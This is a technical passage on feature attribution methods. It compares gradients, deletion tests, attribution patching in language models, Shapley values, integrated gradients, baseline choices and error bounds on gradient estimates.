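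Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make a compound mutagenic and that five others counteract this. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 substructures by their average derivative. Nine of the ten toxic ones came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138, almost the lowest possible. The tenth toxic substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contain it, and the random split left too few of them in the training set.

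The gradients probably worked, even though counts can only change in whole steps, partly because the model is smooth. Its prediction depends on how similar a compound is to each training compound, and the similarity is e^(−w·d²), where d is the distance between them and w is a constant. Baehrens and colleagues normalised the counts, so the average squared distance between two random compounds is about 2 × 142 = 284. Suppose w is 1/284, which makes similarity fall off over roughly the typical distance between compounds. If one compound in 50 contains a certain substructure, adding it moves a compound by about 7 standard deviations. The squared distance is then about 51, so the changed compound still has a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The slope can change only a little within such a step, and the step is shorter for more common substructures.

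The check was also lenient, because it needed only the right sign and a rough order, and averaging over thousands of compounds hides errors at single ones. Baehrens and colleagues compared the gradients with established chemistry, not with what the classifier predicts when a substructure is added. The result shows that the classifier learned real chemistry and that its average slopes reflect this, but not how accurate the slope is for any one compound.

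### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

In 2016, Arras and colleagues tested squared derivatives on a text classifier by deleting words. The classifier was a convolutional network that processes two neighbouring words at a time. It identified the correct topic for 80% of test posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics. The network represents each word by an embedding of 300 numbers, and a word's sensitivity score was the sum of the squared derivatives with respect to those numbers.

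The rival method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score, dividing each neuron's share of it among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. The words' shares add up to roughly the whole score, and words that count against the topic get negative shares.

The researchers used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted words from the highest score down, replacing each word's embedding with zeros, and tracked the accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster when they ranked words by squared derivatives than when they deleted words at random, so the derivatives did identify words that mattered. It fell faster still when they ranked words by relevance propagation.

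Words were deleted from posts that the network had misclassified, starting with the lowest scores, to try to remove the words that counted against the true topic. Deleting words by their relevance propagation scores raised the accuracy. Deleting the words with the smallest squared derivatives had less effect than deleting words at random. This is unsurprising, because squares can't be negative, so the lowest scores go to words the network hardly responds to. Words that count against the topic can have large squares and be deleted last.

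In 2017, Arras and colleagues repeated the tests on three networks, which read one, two or three words at a time. They deleted up to 50 words per post, and in misclassified posts they also deleted words that supported the wrong topic. Relevance propagation did best in every comparison.

These results are weaker evidence about derivatives than they seem. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) point out in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* that, if a network's only nonlinear functions are rectifiers, a standard form of relevance propagation is practically equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. The networks that Arras and colleagues tested use rectifiers, although their version of the method also spreads the offsets over the words. So the tests largely compare squaring the derivatives, which discards their sign, with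 multiplying the same derivatives by the word's embedding. The product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the embedding to zero, which is exactly the change the tests make.

For the two-word network, the two methods identified the same word as most important in 81.9% of 1,165 posts on three topics, compared with about half for the linear SVM. They agreed on the top four words in only 4.0% of posts.

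Arras and colleagues compared the methods on the SVM by summarising each post using the scores of its words, then classifying the summaries by their nearest neighbours. Squared weights did only slightly worse than contributions on this test, with an accuracy of 78.4% against 79.8%. Recording only which words were present gave 66.7%. But the scores were computed for the topic that the SVM had predicted, so the summaries already contained information about its prediction. They ran no deletion tests on the SVM, where the effect of deleting words can mostly be worked out algebraically.

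### What a deletion test rewards

Deletion measures how a classifier actually responds to a change, but the change is artificial. After 50 deletions, a 100-word post has lost half its text. Poerner and colleagues object that deletion tests use syntactically broken inputs, which can introduce artefacts. Accuracy may then drop because the input is unusual as well as because the words are missing. In the newsgroup networks, the zero embedding that replaced deleted words was not entirely unusual, because Arras and colleagues also used it for words without a pre-trained embedding. But those words presumably never made up half of a post, least of all the half most relevant to the topic.

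A deletion test also favours methods that resemble it. One such method replaces each word with zeros and records how far the model's score falls. By definition, its top word is the one whose deletion lowers the score most, so no other method can beat it on the first deletion. The advantage shrinks with later deletions, because two words that can stand in for each other both look unimportant when deleted one at a time. Gradient times embedding and relevance propagation share part of the advantage, since both implicitly compare the word with zero. If the test replaced each word with a different word, the ranking of the methods could change.

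The ranking also changes between networks. Poerner and colleagues describe a test in which Ancona and colleagues deleted single words from the input to a recurrent sentiment network, which reads a text word by word. Gradient times embedding and integrated gradients tied for first place, and relevance propagation did worse. The two groups handled the network's internal gates differently, which may explain some of the reversal.

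### Documents made of mixed sentences

Poerner and colleagues designed a test that leaves sentences intact. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. They then had a network classify each hybrid and used each explanation method to find the word most relevant to the predicted class. They counted a hit if that word came from a document whose true label was that class.

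They trained five kinds of network on 20 Newsgroups and five on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Four of the five kinds are recurrent or partly recurrent. The table gives the share of hits on newsgroup posts for three of them:

| Method | Convolutional | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Deleting the word | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
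| Relevance propagation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Linear model fitted to short extracts | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The length of the gradient ranks words exactly as the squared derivatives of Arras and colleagues do. It did reasonably well on the convolutional network, the kind of network used in the deletion tests above, but barely beat chance on the LSTM. On the Yelp reviews it scored 0.61 to 0.70, where chance was 0.66 to 0.70, and it beat chance by at most 0.02 on any network. With only two classes, a word that counts strongly against "positive" has as long a gradient as one that counts strongly for it. Multiplying the same gradient by the embedding raised the Yelp scores to between 0.77 and 0.88. Much of the useful information was therefore in the derivatives but was lost when only the gradient's length was used.

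This test doesn't compare derivatives with measured effects. Measuring the effect of deleting each word scored worse than gradient times embedding on all three networks in the table, even though gradient times embedding only estimates that effect. On the convolutional network for Yelp, deletion scored 0.61 and choosing a random word scored 0.66. Hybrid documents often contain several words that support the class, so deleting one may have little effect. A positive review can also contain negative sentences, so the correct answers in this test are approximate.

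In a second test, networks predicted whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural, and a method scored a hit if it identified the verb's subject. One word usually decides the answer in this task, and replacing single words with zeros had hit rates of 0.85 to 0.91. Gradient times embedding got 0.56 to 0.81. The length of the gradient got 0.19 to 0.63, below the roughly 0.66 from always choosing the word just before the verb. The linear model fitted to short extracts had been the best method overall on hybrid documents, but it didn't beat that rule by more than a point on any network. One benchmark can't establish which method is best, because a method's score depends heavily on the kind of evidence in the text.

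### Simulated data with known effects

With simulated data, researchers know each feature's effect because they wrote the formula. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, began with the outcome

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise,

where X₄ is binary and the other features are continuous. They trained a rectifier network on 2,000 examples and computed its gradients on 1,000 test examples. The derivatives for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were consistently close to 1, and those for X₃ varied widely, as they should for a square. This is a success for the derivative as an estimate of measured effects. Switching X₄ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 1, and the network's slope was about 1 even though it had seen no values in between.

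In their main simulations, which used 12 features with additive effects, they instead correlated each feature's explanation with its contribution, the part of the outcome that the feature's present value adds. They averaged the results over 200 networks. For plain gradients, the correlations were scattered around zero for continuous features and negative for categorical features, strongly so for binary ones. Methods that compare a feature with its average value, and approximations to Shapley values, had high correlations throughout.

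Derivatives can have the right sign and still correlate negatively with a feature's contributions. Suppose a network computes 1.2x − 0.2x² for a binary feature x. The feature contributes 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, and the slopes at those values are 1.2 and 0.8. Both slopes are within 20% of the measured effect of 1, but the correlation is −1 because the slope is lower where the contribution is higher. For a binary feature, the correlation depends only on which of the two slopes is larger. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave unusually around 0 and 1, and a slight flattening towards the extreme values would be enough to produce their result. Their correlations are good evidence that a derivative isn't a contribution, but they don't show whether it predicts the effect of a change.

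In a third simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method ranked features by the absolute values of its scores to find them. Plain gradients separated these 10 from the rest almost perfectly for linear effects and for categorical features. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, a common way to make sensitivity maps less speckled, worked less well for the categorical features. Koenen and Wright suggest that the noise smoothed the gradients too much.

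The simulated features were uncorrelated and didn't interact, so the simulations didn't test suppressor variables, duplicated features or rules such as OR, the cases where derivatives would be most likely to fail.

### Swapping values inside a language model

Research on the inner workings of language models provides a much more direct test. To find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, for example in a name, and then rerun it on one prompt with a single internal value a replaced by the value a′ from the other. The resulting change in the model's output, M(a′) − M(a), is a measured effect.

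Each measurement takes a separate run, and there can be a great many values to test. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the measurement with the estimate

∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Internal values are continuous, so the derivative is defined without inventing intermediate values, but the swap is still a finite change. Patching is also open to the objection to deletion tests, because it combines values that may never occur together in a normal run.

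*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) made an early comparison on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. For the largest outliers, the output curve flattened between the two values, so its initial slope exaggerated the total change. The estimates were still useful for ranking connections. They were good at finding the ones that human researchers had previously identified as responsible for a behaviour, and on two of three tasks they did this better than a much slower method that uses real patching.

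Syed and colleagues also note that the estimate is useless when the output is the distance between the model's predictions and its original ones, which some researchers measure. This distance is zero before any swap and can't be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where every derivative is zero however large the effects are.

Kramár and colleagues found two main reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturated attention. In their example with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights exactly. The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error that changes the indirect effect to −9.9 reduces the estimated total to 0.1. To make such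 errors less likely, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They still recommend attribution patching only as a filter, followed by measuring the actual effects of the components with the highest estimates. In that role, it outperformed all the other fast methods they tried.

How much saturation matters depends on the size of the change. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only when its attention score rises by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001, a rise of 6.9 lifts the weight to about 0.5, but the initial slope predicts an increase of only 0.007. Swaps of a model's whole internal state at one position mostly changed the scores by less than log(1/α), and they kept 90% of their effect when the researchers held the attention weights fixed. Changes along a specially trained direction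 could reach log(1/α), and much of their unintended effect went through the attention weights.

The same paper found that gradients taken halfway between the two values closely estimated the measured effect. When a dataset contains each swap in both directions, the usual estimate has about twice the error of the halfway estimate, with the opposite sign. For example, the function t³ rises by 1 between t = 0 and t = 1. Its slope at the midpoint is 0.75, which is 0.25 too low, and the average of its slopes at the two ends is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high.

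### How large are the errors now?

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The errors below are averages for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the errors with their second-derivative correction, applied in five steps.

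| Task | Models | Error of the gradient estimate | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Continuing a range of years with a later year | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Completing a factual statement | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The error depends more on the task than on model size. Factual statements had large errors in every model, including the largest, and the correction helped little. Adding up gradients along the path from a to a′ should also approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps it left almost the same error as the correction (40.6% against 40.7% in one model and 31.9% against 32.1% in another). Since two different methods left such similar errors, part of the error may come from something other than curvature.

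Derivative scores can rank effects fairly well even when they are far off on the sizes. For factual statements in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the error was 52%, but the rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Misses tend to occur near the cutoff. One head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

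The ratio that Zhang and Wang propose as a warning sign is useful but imprecise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the swap, rather than from the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. A correction based only on that local curve produced errors above 750%. Checking a single unit for saturation therefore isn't enough to tell whether its derivative can be trusted.

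The errors follow patterns, so a few real measurements can reduce them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components share a sign. They measure a small sample of components with both large and small estimates, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same total time to measure only the components with the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17–26% in a 9-billion-parameter model and by 14–18% in a 32-billion-parameter model. The sample has to be representative, because when the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

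A component's error also tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used measurements from earlier prompts to cut the error of the average effects for factual statements by 75–79% in two models. These averages aren't directly comparable with the errors in the table, but the result suggests that much of the derivatives' error on such tasks comes from a persistent bias. On the name task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because the sample was again unrepresentative: the earlier measurements had concentrated on cases with large estimates.

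## What do methods based on whole changes repair, and at what cost?

Measuring a few effects directly made the gradient estimates in language models more accurate. Several methods base the whole explanation on full-sized changes. They move features from their current values to a baseline, then either compare the outputs before and after or add up the slopes along the way.

### Removing one feature

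The simplest method sets one feature to its baseline bᵢ and records how much the output changes:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = bᵢ).

Removal with a baseline of 0 gives the link in the email a score of 0.9999, compared with a derivative of 0.0009. For the rectifier example 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, it gives 1, compared with a derivative of 0. It also gives the same result for x, x² and x + 10x(1 − x), because it uses only their values at 0 and 1. Removal works on decision trees too.

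For the account with two failed logins, the result depends on the baseline. A count of 2 raises the probability of an attack by about 10⁻¹² compared with a count of 0, and lowers it by almost 1 compared with a count of 10. Both results are correct, since two failed logins are about as harmless as none and far less suspicious than ten.

Removal still gives 0 to both words in the review that contains "excellent" and "superb". Ancona and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a network that recognises digits. They ranked the pixels of a handwritten zero by removal and by integrated gradients, then blacked them out in each order, most important first. The removal ranking lowered the output faster for about the first 20 pixels. After that, integrated gradients did better, probably because many pixels matter only in combination.

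### Removing a set of features

An obvious remedy is to remove several features together. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, did this for a company that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the page's label, provided that removing only some of them doesn't. Their search works as follows:

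1. Remove each word on its own. If the label changes, that word is an explanation.
2. Among the combinations that didn't change the label, pick the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class.
3. Add each of the page's other words to it in turn and test the results, skipping any combination that contains an explanation already found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 30 times.

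For the film review, step 1 finds nothing and step 3 finds the pair "excellent" and "superb". For the spam email with "prize" and "free", step 1 finds only "prize". If the email also contains "meeting", its score is only 0.5, so removing either "prize" or "free" changes the label. The same weights therefore give different explanations for different emails.

For a linear SVM whose features are zero for absent words and positive for present ones, the search always finds a smallest possible explanation. Removing a word lowers the score by its weight times its value. If any k words can change the label, the k words with the largest products can too.

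This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear classifiers. If the output for a 100-word review stays at exactly 1 as long as either "excellent" or "superb" remains, removing any single word changes nothing. The search then has no basis for choosing which word to extend and may use up its 30 rounds before it tries the right pair. Testing all combinations would solve this, but 100 words form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

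Martens and Provost tested the search on a dataset of 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a linear SVM, it explained 84% of the test pages using at most 30 words. The smallest explanation for a page averaged 15.1 words, and the first one took about 3 seconds to find. With a nonlinear SVM, the search explained 82% of the pages with an average of 11.1 words but took almost 3 minutes, mainly because that SVM computes scores more slowly. By comparison, a list of the words with the largest weights needed more than 2,000 words before it contained a complete explanation for half of the pages.

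The explanations also exposed errors in the data. Some pages that people had labelled harmless contained obviously adult words. But the method can't give a short explanation if a page contains very many adult words, and it doesn't show how much each word in the explanation matters.

In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count changes in both directions between an input and a baseline with the opposite label. The first count is the smallest number of features that must take the baseline's values to change the input's label. The second is the smallest number that must take the input's values to change the baseline's label. For the film review, the counts are 2 and 1, because making the review negative requires removing both words, but adding either one makes an empty review positive. If the classifier required both words, the counts would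 be 1 and 2. They also let the user exclude features that nobody can change, such as age in a loan application.

### Shapley values

Shapley values give each feature a number and still take combinations into account. Start with every feature at its baseline and switch the features to their present values one by one. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs on its turn, averaged over all possible orders. In the film review, the word that comes first always raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing:

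| Order | "excellent" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" first | 1 | 0 |
| "superb" first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An equivalent formula runs over sets of features instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of s features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their present values. The results always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

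Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the output over all possible values of the missing features, counting each value as equally likely, instead of using a single baseline. If neither word is known, the expected output of OR is 0.75, because three of the four combinations give 1. Learning that one word is present raises this to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each word therefore gets the average of 0.25 and 0, which is 0.125.

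With a baseline of zero, each word gets 0.5 whether the classifier needs both words (AND) or either one (OR). These scores therefore can't be used to distinguish words that are both necessary from words that are interchangeable, though the two counts of Sun and colleagues can. Averaging over the possible values instead of using a zero baseline separates the cases here, since each word gets 0.375 with AND.

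### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients keep the derivative but compute it at many points. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, average each partial derivative along the line, and multiply by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

For the pump with a vibration of 3, the slope of v² rises from 0 to 6 along the line from zero to the input. The average slope is 3, so the vibration is credited with 3 × 3 = 9, which is its true contribution. Multiplying the final slope by the input gave 18. In the film review, both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each word is credited with 0.5.

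For the two failed logins, integrated gradients give about 0 from a baseline of 0. From a baseline of 10, the line crosses the steep region around 7.5. The average slope is 1/8 and the count changes by −8, so the result is about −1. Removal gives the same results, as it must with only one feature, because integrated gradients, like Shapley values, always add up to the total change in output.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up slopes at separate points. With 4 equally spaced points between 10 and 2, the result for the failed logins is −0.71, but with 20 it is −1.00. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the results add up to the change in output and using more points if they don't.

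Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1 because it is always the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5 because neither can raise the minimum until the other has increased. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had also presented integrated gradients as the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves uniqueness from other sets of requirements. Such proofs can justify a way of dividing the total, but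 not the choice of baseline.

With discrete features, integrated gradients repair only part of the original problem. For a single feature, the values between 0 and 1 no longer matter, but for several features they can. Take the score

x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂.

The last term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the score equals x₁ + x₂ for every possible input. At (1, 1), removal and Shapley values both assign 1 to each feature. Integrated gradients assign 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, because the last term is not zero along the line they integrate over.

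### Paths between words

Text classifiers that use embeddings have this problem too, since a straight line from one word's embedding to another passes through points that don't correspond to words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie closer to real words. This method did better than ordinary integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also uses a nonlinear path.

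*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time towards the baseline and keeps the others fixed, because moving every word at once, as the usual method does, destroys the sentence. Its baseline is the embedding of the "mask" token, which replaces missing words in the training of many language models.

Moving only one word's embedding keeps most of the sentence intact, but the method can then no longer handle redundancy. The integrated gradients for that embedding must add up to the change in output when the mask replaces the word, so apart from rescaling and approximation error, the method computes the effect of removing one word. In the film review, it would give 0 to both "excellent" and "superb".

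### One formula for linear SVMs

For a linear SVM, the differences between these methods disappear. Since the score changes by a feature's weight times the size of the move, removal gives feature i

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

Integrated gradients multiply xᵢ − bᵢ by the average slope. In a linear model the slope is wᵢ everywhere, so the result is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Shapley values give the same result, because switching feature i from bᵢ to xᵢ changes the score by that amount regardless of the order in which features are switched. Ancona and colleagues prove a partial converse for the methods they compare. The values assigned to every possible set of features match the effect of removing that set only if the model behaves linearly.

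When Shapley values are computed with random values for missing features instead of fixed ones, those random values can come from the whole dataset or only from examples that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

Suppose a classifier's score equals x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the classifier doesn't use. Each feature is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the input is (1, 1). Drawing values from all the data gives x₁ a contribution of 1 and x₂ a contribution of 0. Drawing them from matching examples gives each feature 0.5, because x₂ determines x₁. Using matching examples avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can assign a contribution to a feature that the classifier never uses.

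Neither version removes suppressor variables. For the faulty pump at (0, −1), drawing values from matching examples only lowers the floor sensor's contribution from 1 to 0.5.

### Which baseline?

When features are independent, the baseline is the only choice left to make for a linear SVM. The spam email that contains "prize" and "free" shows how much this choice matters. The last row assumes that the four words occur in 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of emails.

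| Baseline | prize | free | meeting | offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every word | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every word | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Average email | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

A baseline of 0 compares the email with an empty one, so absent words receive no attribution. If the baseline is an average email instead, the absence of "meeting" counts as evidence for spam, and as slightly stronger evidence than the presence of "free".

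Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over a word's presence and absence with equal probability. This gives the same results as a baseline of 0.5, although no email can have that value. It also brings back much of the original problem. Each word's contribution is plus or minus half its weight, depending on whether the word is present, so ranking words by the size of their contributions gives the same order for every email, as it does with the gradient.

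Researchers often try to avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over many, a practice that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews. For a linear score, the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) over many baselines equals the result for their mean, so researchers still have to choose which baselines to include.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero, such as a black image. Tabular data rarely has such a neutral baseline, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the explanation fundamentally. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the mean as the baseline for features inside a language model. About 87% of these features' values are zero, and a zero baseline would give those values a contribution of zero. However, a mean may describe a case that never occurs,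 which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises as a possible problem for models of physical systems.

That paper also argues that having to choose a baseline has an advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear which question is being asked. A mechanic who wants to know why a pump differs from a healthy one should use the healthy pump's readings as the baseline. The choice is harder to defend when nobody has a particular comparison in mind. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting the baseline with every explanation, because explanations computed from different baselines are answers to different questions and may not even correlate.

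### Computing time and impossible inputs

A derivative needs one pass forwards and one backwards through a network, however many features there are. The other methods usually cost more:

| Method | Work for n features | Inputs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | n + 1 scores | one feature at its baseline |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 2ⁿ scores | every mixture of input and baseline |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20–300 gradients | points between input and baseline |

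Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features takes more than a million scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate them by sampling random orders and random values for the missing features. In the worst case, this takes about 65,000 samples per feature to keep 99% of the errors below 0.01, and each sample takes two scores. About a thousand samples per feature were often enough for a fairly small error. Even so, explaining one prediction from a model with 279 features took more than an hour on their laptop.

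Mixing an input with a baseline can also produce cases that never occur, such as a patient with a baby's height and an adult's weight. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley values could pick up artefacts from such mixtures, because the network has never seen such inputs. Their own method has the same problem, since points on the straight line between the baseline and the input can be just as unrealistic. For categories, even a baseline of zero is impossible, because a DNA position coded as (0, 0, 0, 0) holds no letter. Replacing one letter with another avoids this, but then the explanation depends on which letter is substituted.

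### Examining a feature's whole range

Some methods need no baseline because they consider every value a feature can take. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs*, write each feature as a midpoint plus or minus half its range and carry these expressions through the SVM's formula. A feature's importance is the size of its term in the result.

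For a linear SVM with features between −1 and 1, the importance is |wᵢ|. In the spam filter, where features run from 0 to 1, it is |wᵢ|/2, or 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.25. This measure accounts for differences in units, since a feature's range changes with its unit, but the explanation is again the same for every email.

For nonlinear SVMs, the method can also miss a relevant feature. It collects all the errors from nonlinear steps in one shared term, which the importance measure ignores. One of Pal and colleagues' examples has a score that contains 2x₁², with x₁ between −1 and 1. The importance of x₁ is 0, although moving x₁ from −1 to 0 can lower the score from 1 to −1 and change the label.

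The method's main advantage is speed. On data about reoffending, it took about 0.2 seconds for a linear SVM, while permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, took 1,976 seconds. The fast method's ranking of the seven numerical features also exactly matched their ranking by how much small disturbances in each one affected the SVM's stability. This is expected for a linear SVM, because disturbing feature i by a given amount moves the score in proportion to |wᵢ|.

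Pal and colleagues also avoid impossible categories by using a representation that records which combinations are valid. An ordinary range for "red or green" includes inputs that are 30% red and 70% green, or fully both.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) searches for two inputs that differ only in chosen features but get different labels. For a tree that tests whether the number of failed logins is above 7, the counts 7 and 8 form such a pair, although the derivative is zero at both. Applied to the spam filter, the same search would show that "offer" never changes a label on its own, which the derivative of 0.5 doesn't reveal. Adding "offer" raises the score by 0.5, which is never enough to make a non-positive score positive.

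The unrestricted search often returns unrealistic pairs. On a model for handwritten digits, it found two meaningless blobs that the model labelled 3 and 8. Varshney and colleagues therefore favour feature values that are common in the data and exclude regions that contain no data. Favouring common values works less well when features are strongly related, because the estimate of how common an input is treats them as independent. This is one reason for also excluding the empty regions. Together, the two restrictions reduced the average distance between the pairs and the nearest real data from 0.57 to 0.17.

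The search is NP-hard even when every tree contains only one test, so no efficient general solution is known. In practice, the program handled models with up to 800 trees. A pair shows that the chosen features can change some decision, which is useful for checking whether a model ever depends on a protected attribute such as sex. It doesn't explain a particular decision, because the search can choose both inputs freely.

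## Under what conditions can a gradient explanation be relied on?

Measuring the effect of a feature's full change usually takes far more computing time than a gradient, so it helps to know when the gradient would give nearly the same answer. This depends on how far the feature moves and how much the slope changes along the way.

### The error bound

Suppose that a feature changes by Δ, and let M be the largest absolute value of the second derivative between the old value and the new one. Then

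|f(x + Δ) − f(x) − f′(x)·Δ| ≤ ½MΔ².

The left side is the gap between the measured effect and the derivative's prediction. The slope can change by at most M·t over a distance t, and adding up these deviations from 0 to |Δ| gives ½MΔ². Doubling Δ therefore quadruples this bound on the error.

For the pump's vibration, the score contains v², whose second derivative is always 2. Tightening the mountings changes the vibration by −2, so the error is at most ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. It is exactly 4, since the derivative predicts a fall of 12 and the score falls by 8. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a lower limit on the error, of the same form, for masking words in a language model. For a single feature, the error is at least ½μΔ² if the second derivative is at least μ in size throughout the change Δ.

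A linear score has M = 0, so the prediction is exact. The prediction is also exact for a multilinear score if only one feature changes. When M is small, different explanation methods also give more similar results. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method meeting three common requirements gives the gradient times the input plus a remainder, and M limits the size of that remainder.

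For the link in the email, the output is σ(20(x − 0.5)) and Δ = 1. The second derivative reaches a maximum M of about 38.5, so the bound is about 19. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a weight of 1 instead of 20, M would be 400 times smaller and the bound would be 0.05. The derivative at x = 0 would then be 0.235, close to the measured effect of 0.245.

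M has to bound the size of the second derivative everywhere between the old value and the new one. At x = 0, the second derivative for the link is only 0.018, which would wrongly suggest an error below 0.01. Checking x = 0, 0.5 and 1 doesn't help, because the second derivative at 0.5 is exactly 0. An estimated M is still useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the error stays within the limit. Zhang and Wang estimated a similar constant for language models from three points along each swap. The resulting limit on the error left after their second-derivative correction held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

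Networks made of rectifiers need extra care because their second derivative is 0 almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the kinks. For example, if x moves from 2 to 0 in 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the derivative at x = 2 predicts no change, but the output falls by 1. Using M = 0 would wrongly imply that the prediction is exact. *GAUGE* (2026) therefore applies its version of the bound to such networks only if the whole change stays within one differentiable region.

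With discrete features, M depends on how the formula behaves at values the classifier never receives. For example, the functions x and x + 10x(1 − x) give the same outputs at 0 and 1, but the bound for a move from 0 to 1 is 0 for the first and 10 for the second.

### Faithfulness near the input

Potyka and colleagues defend gradient explanations for differentiable classifiers on continuous data, using two definitions of faithfulness. The first, *qualitative faithfulness*, concerns the signs of the feature scores. A method is locally qualitatively faithful if, within some distance of each input, increasing a feature with a positive score raises the probability of the class and decreasing it lowers the probability, and the reverse is true for a feature with a negative score. It is globally qualitatively faithful if this holds at any distance.

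The gradient is provably locally faithful for every differentiable classifier. It is also globally faithful if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that no feature raises the classifier's output in one place and lowers it in another. No other locally faithful method can contradict the sign of a nonzero derivative.

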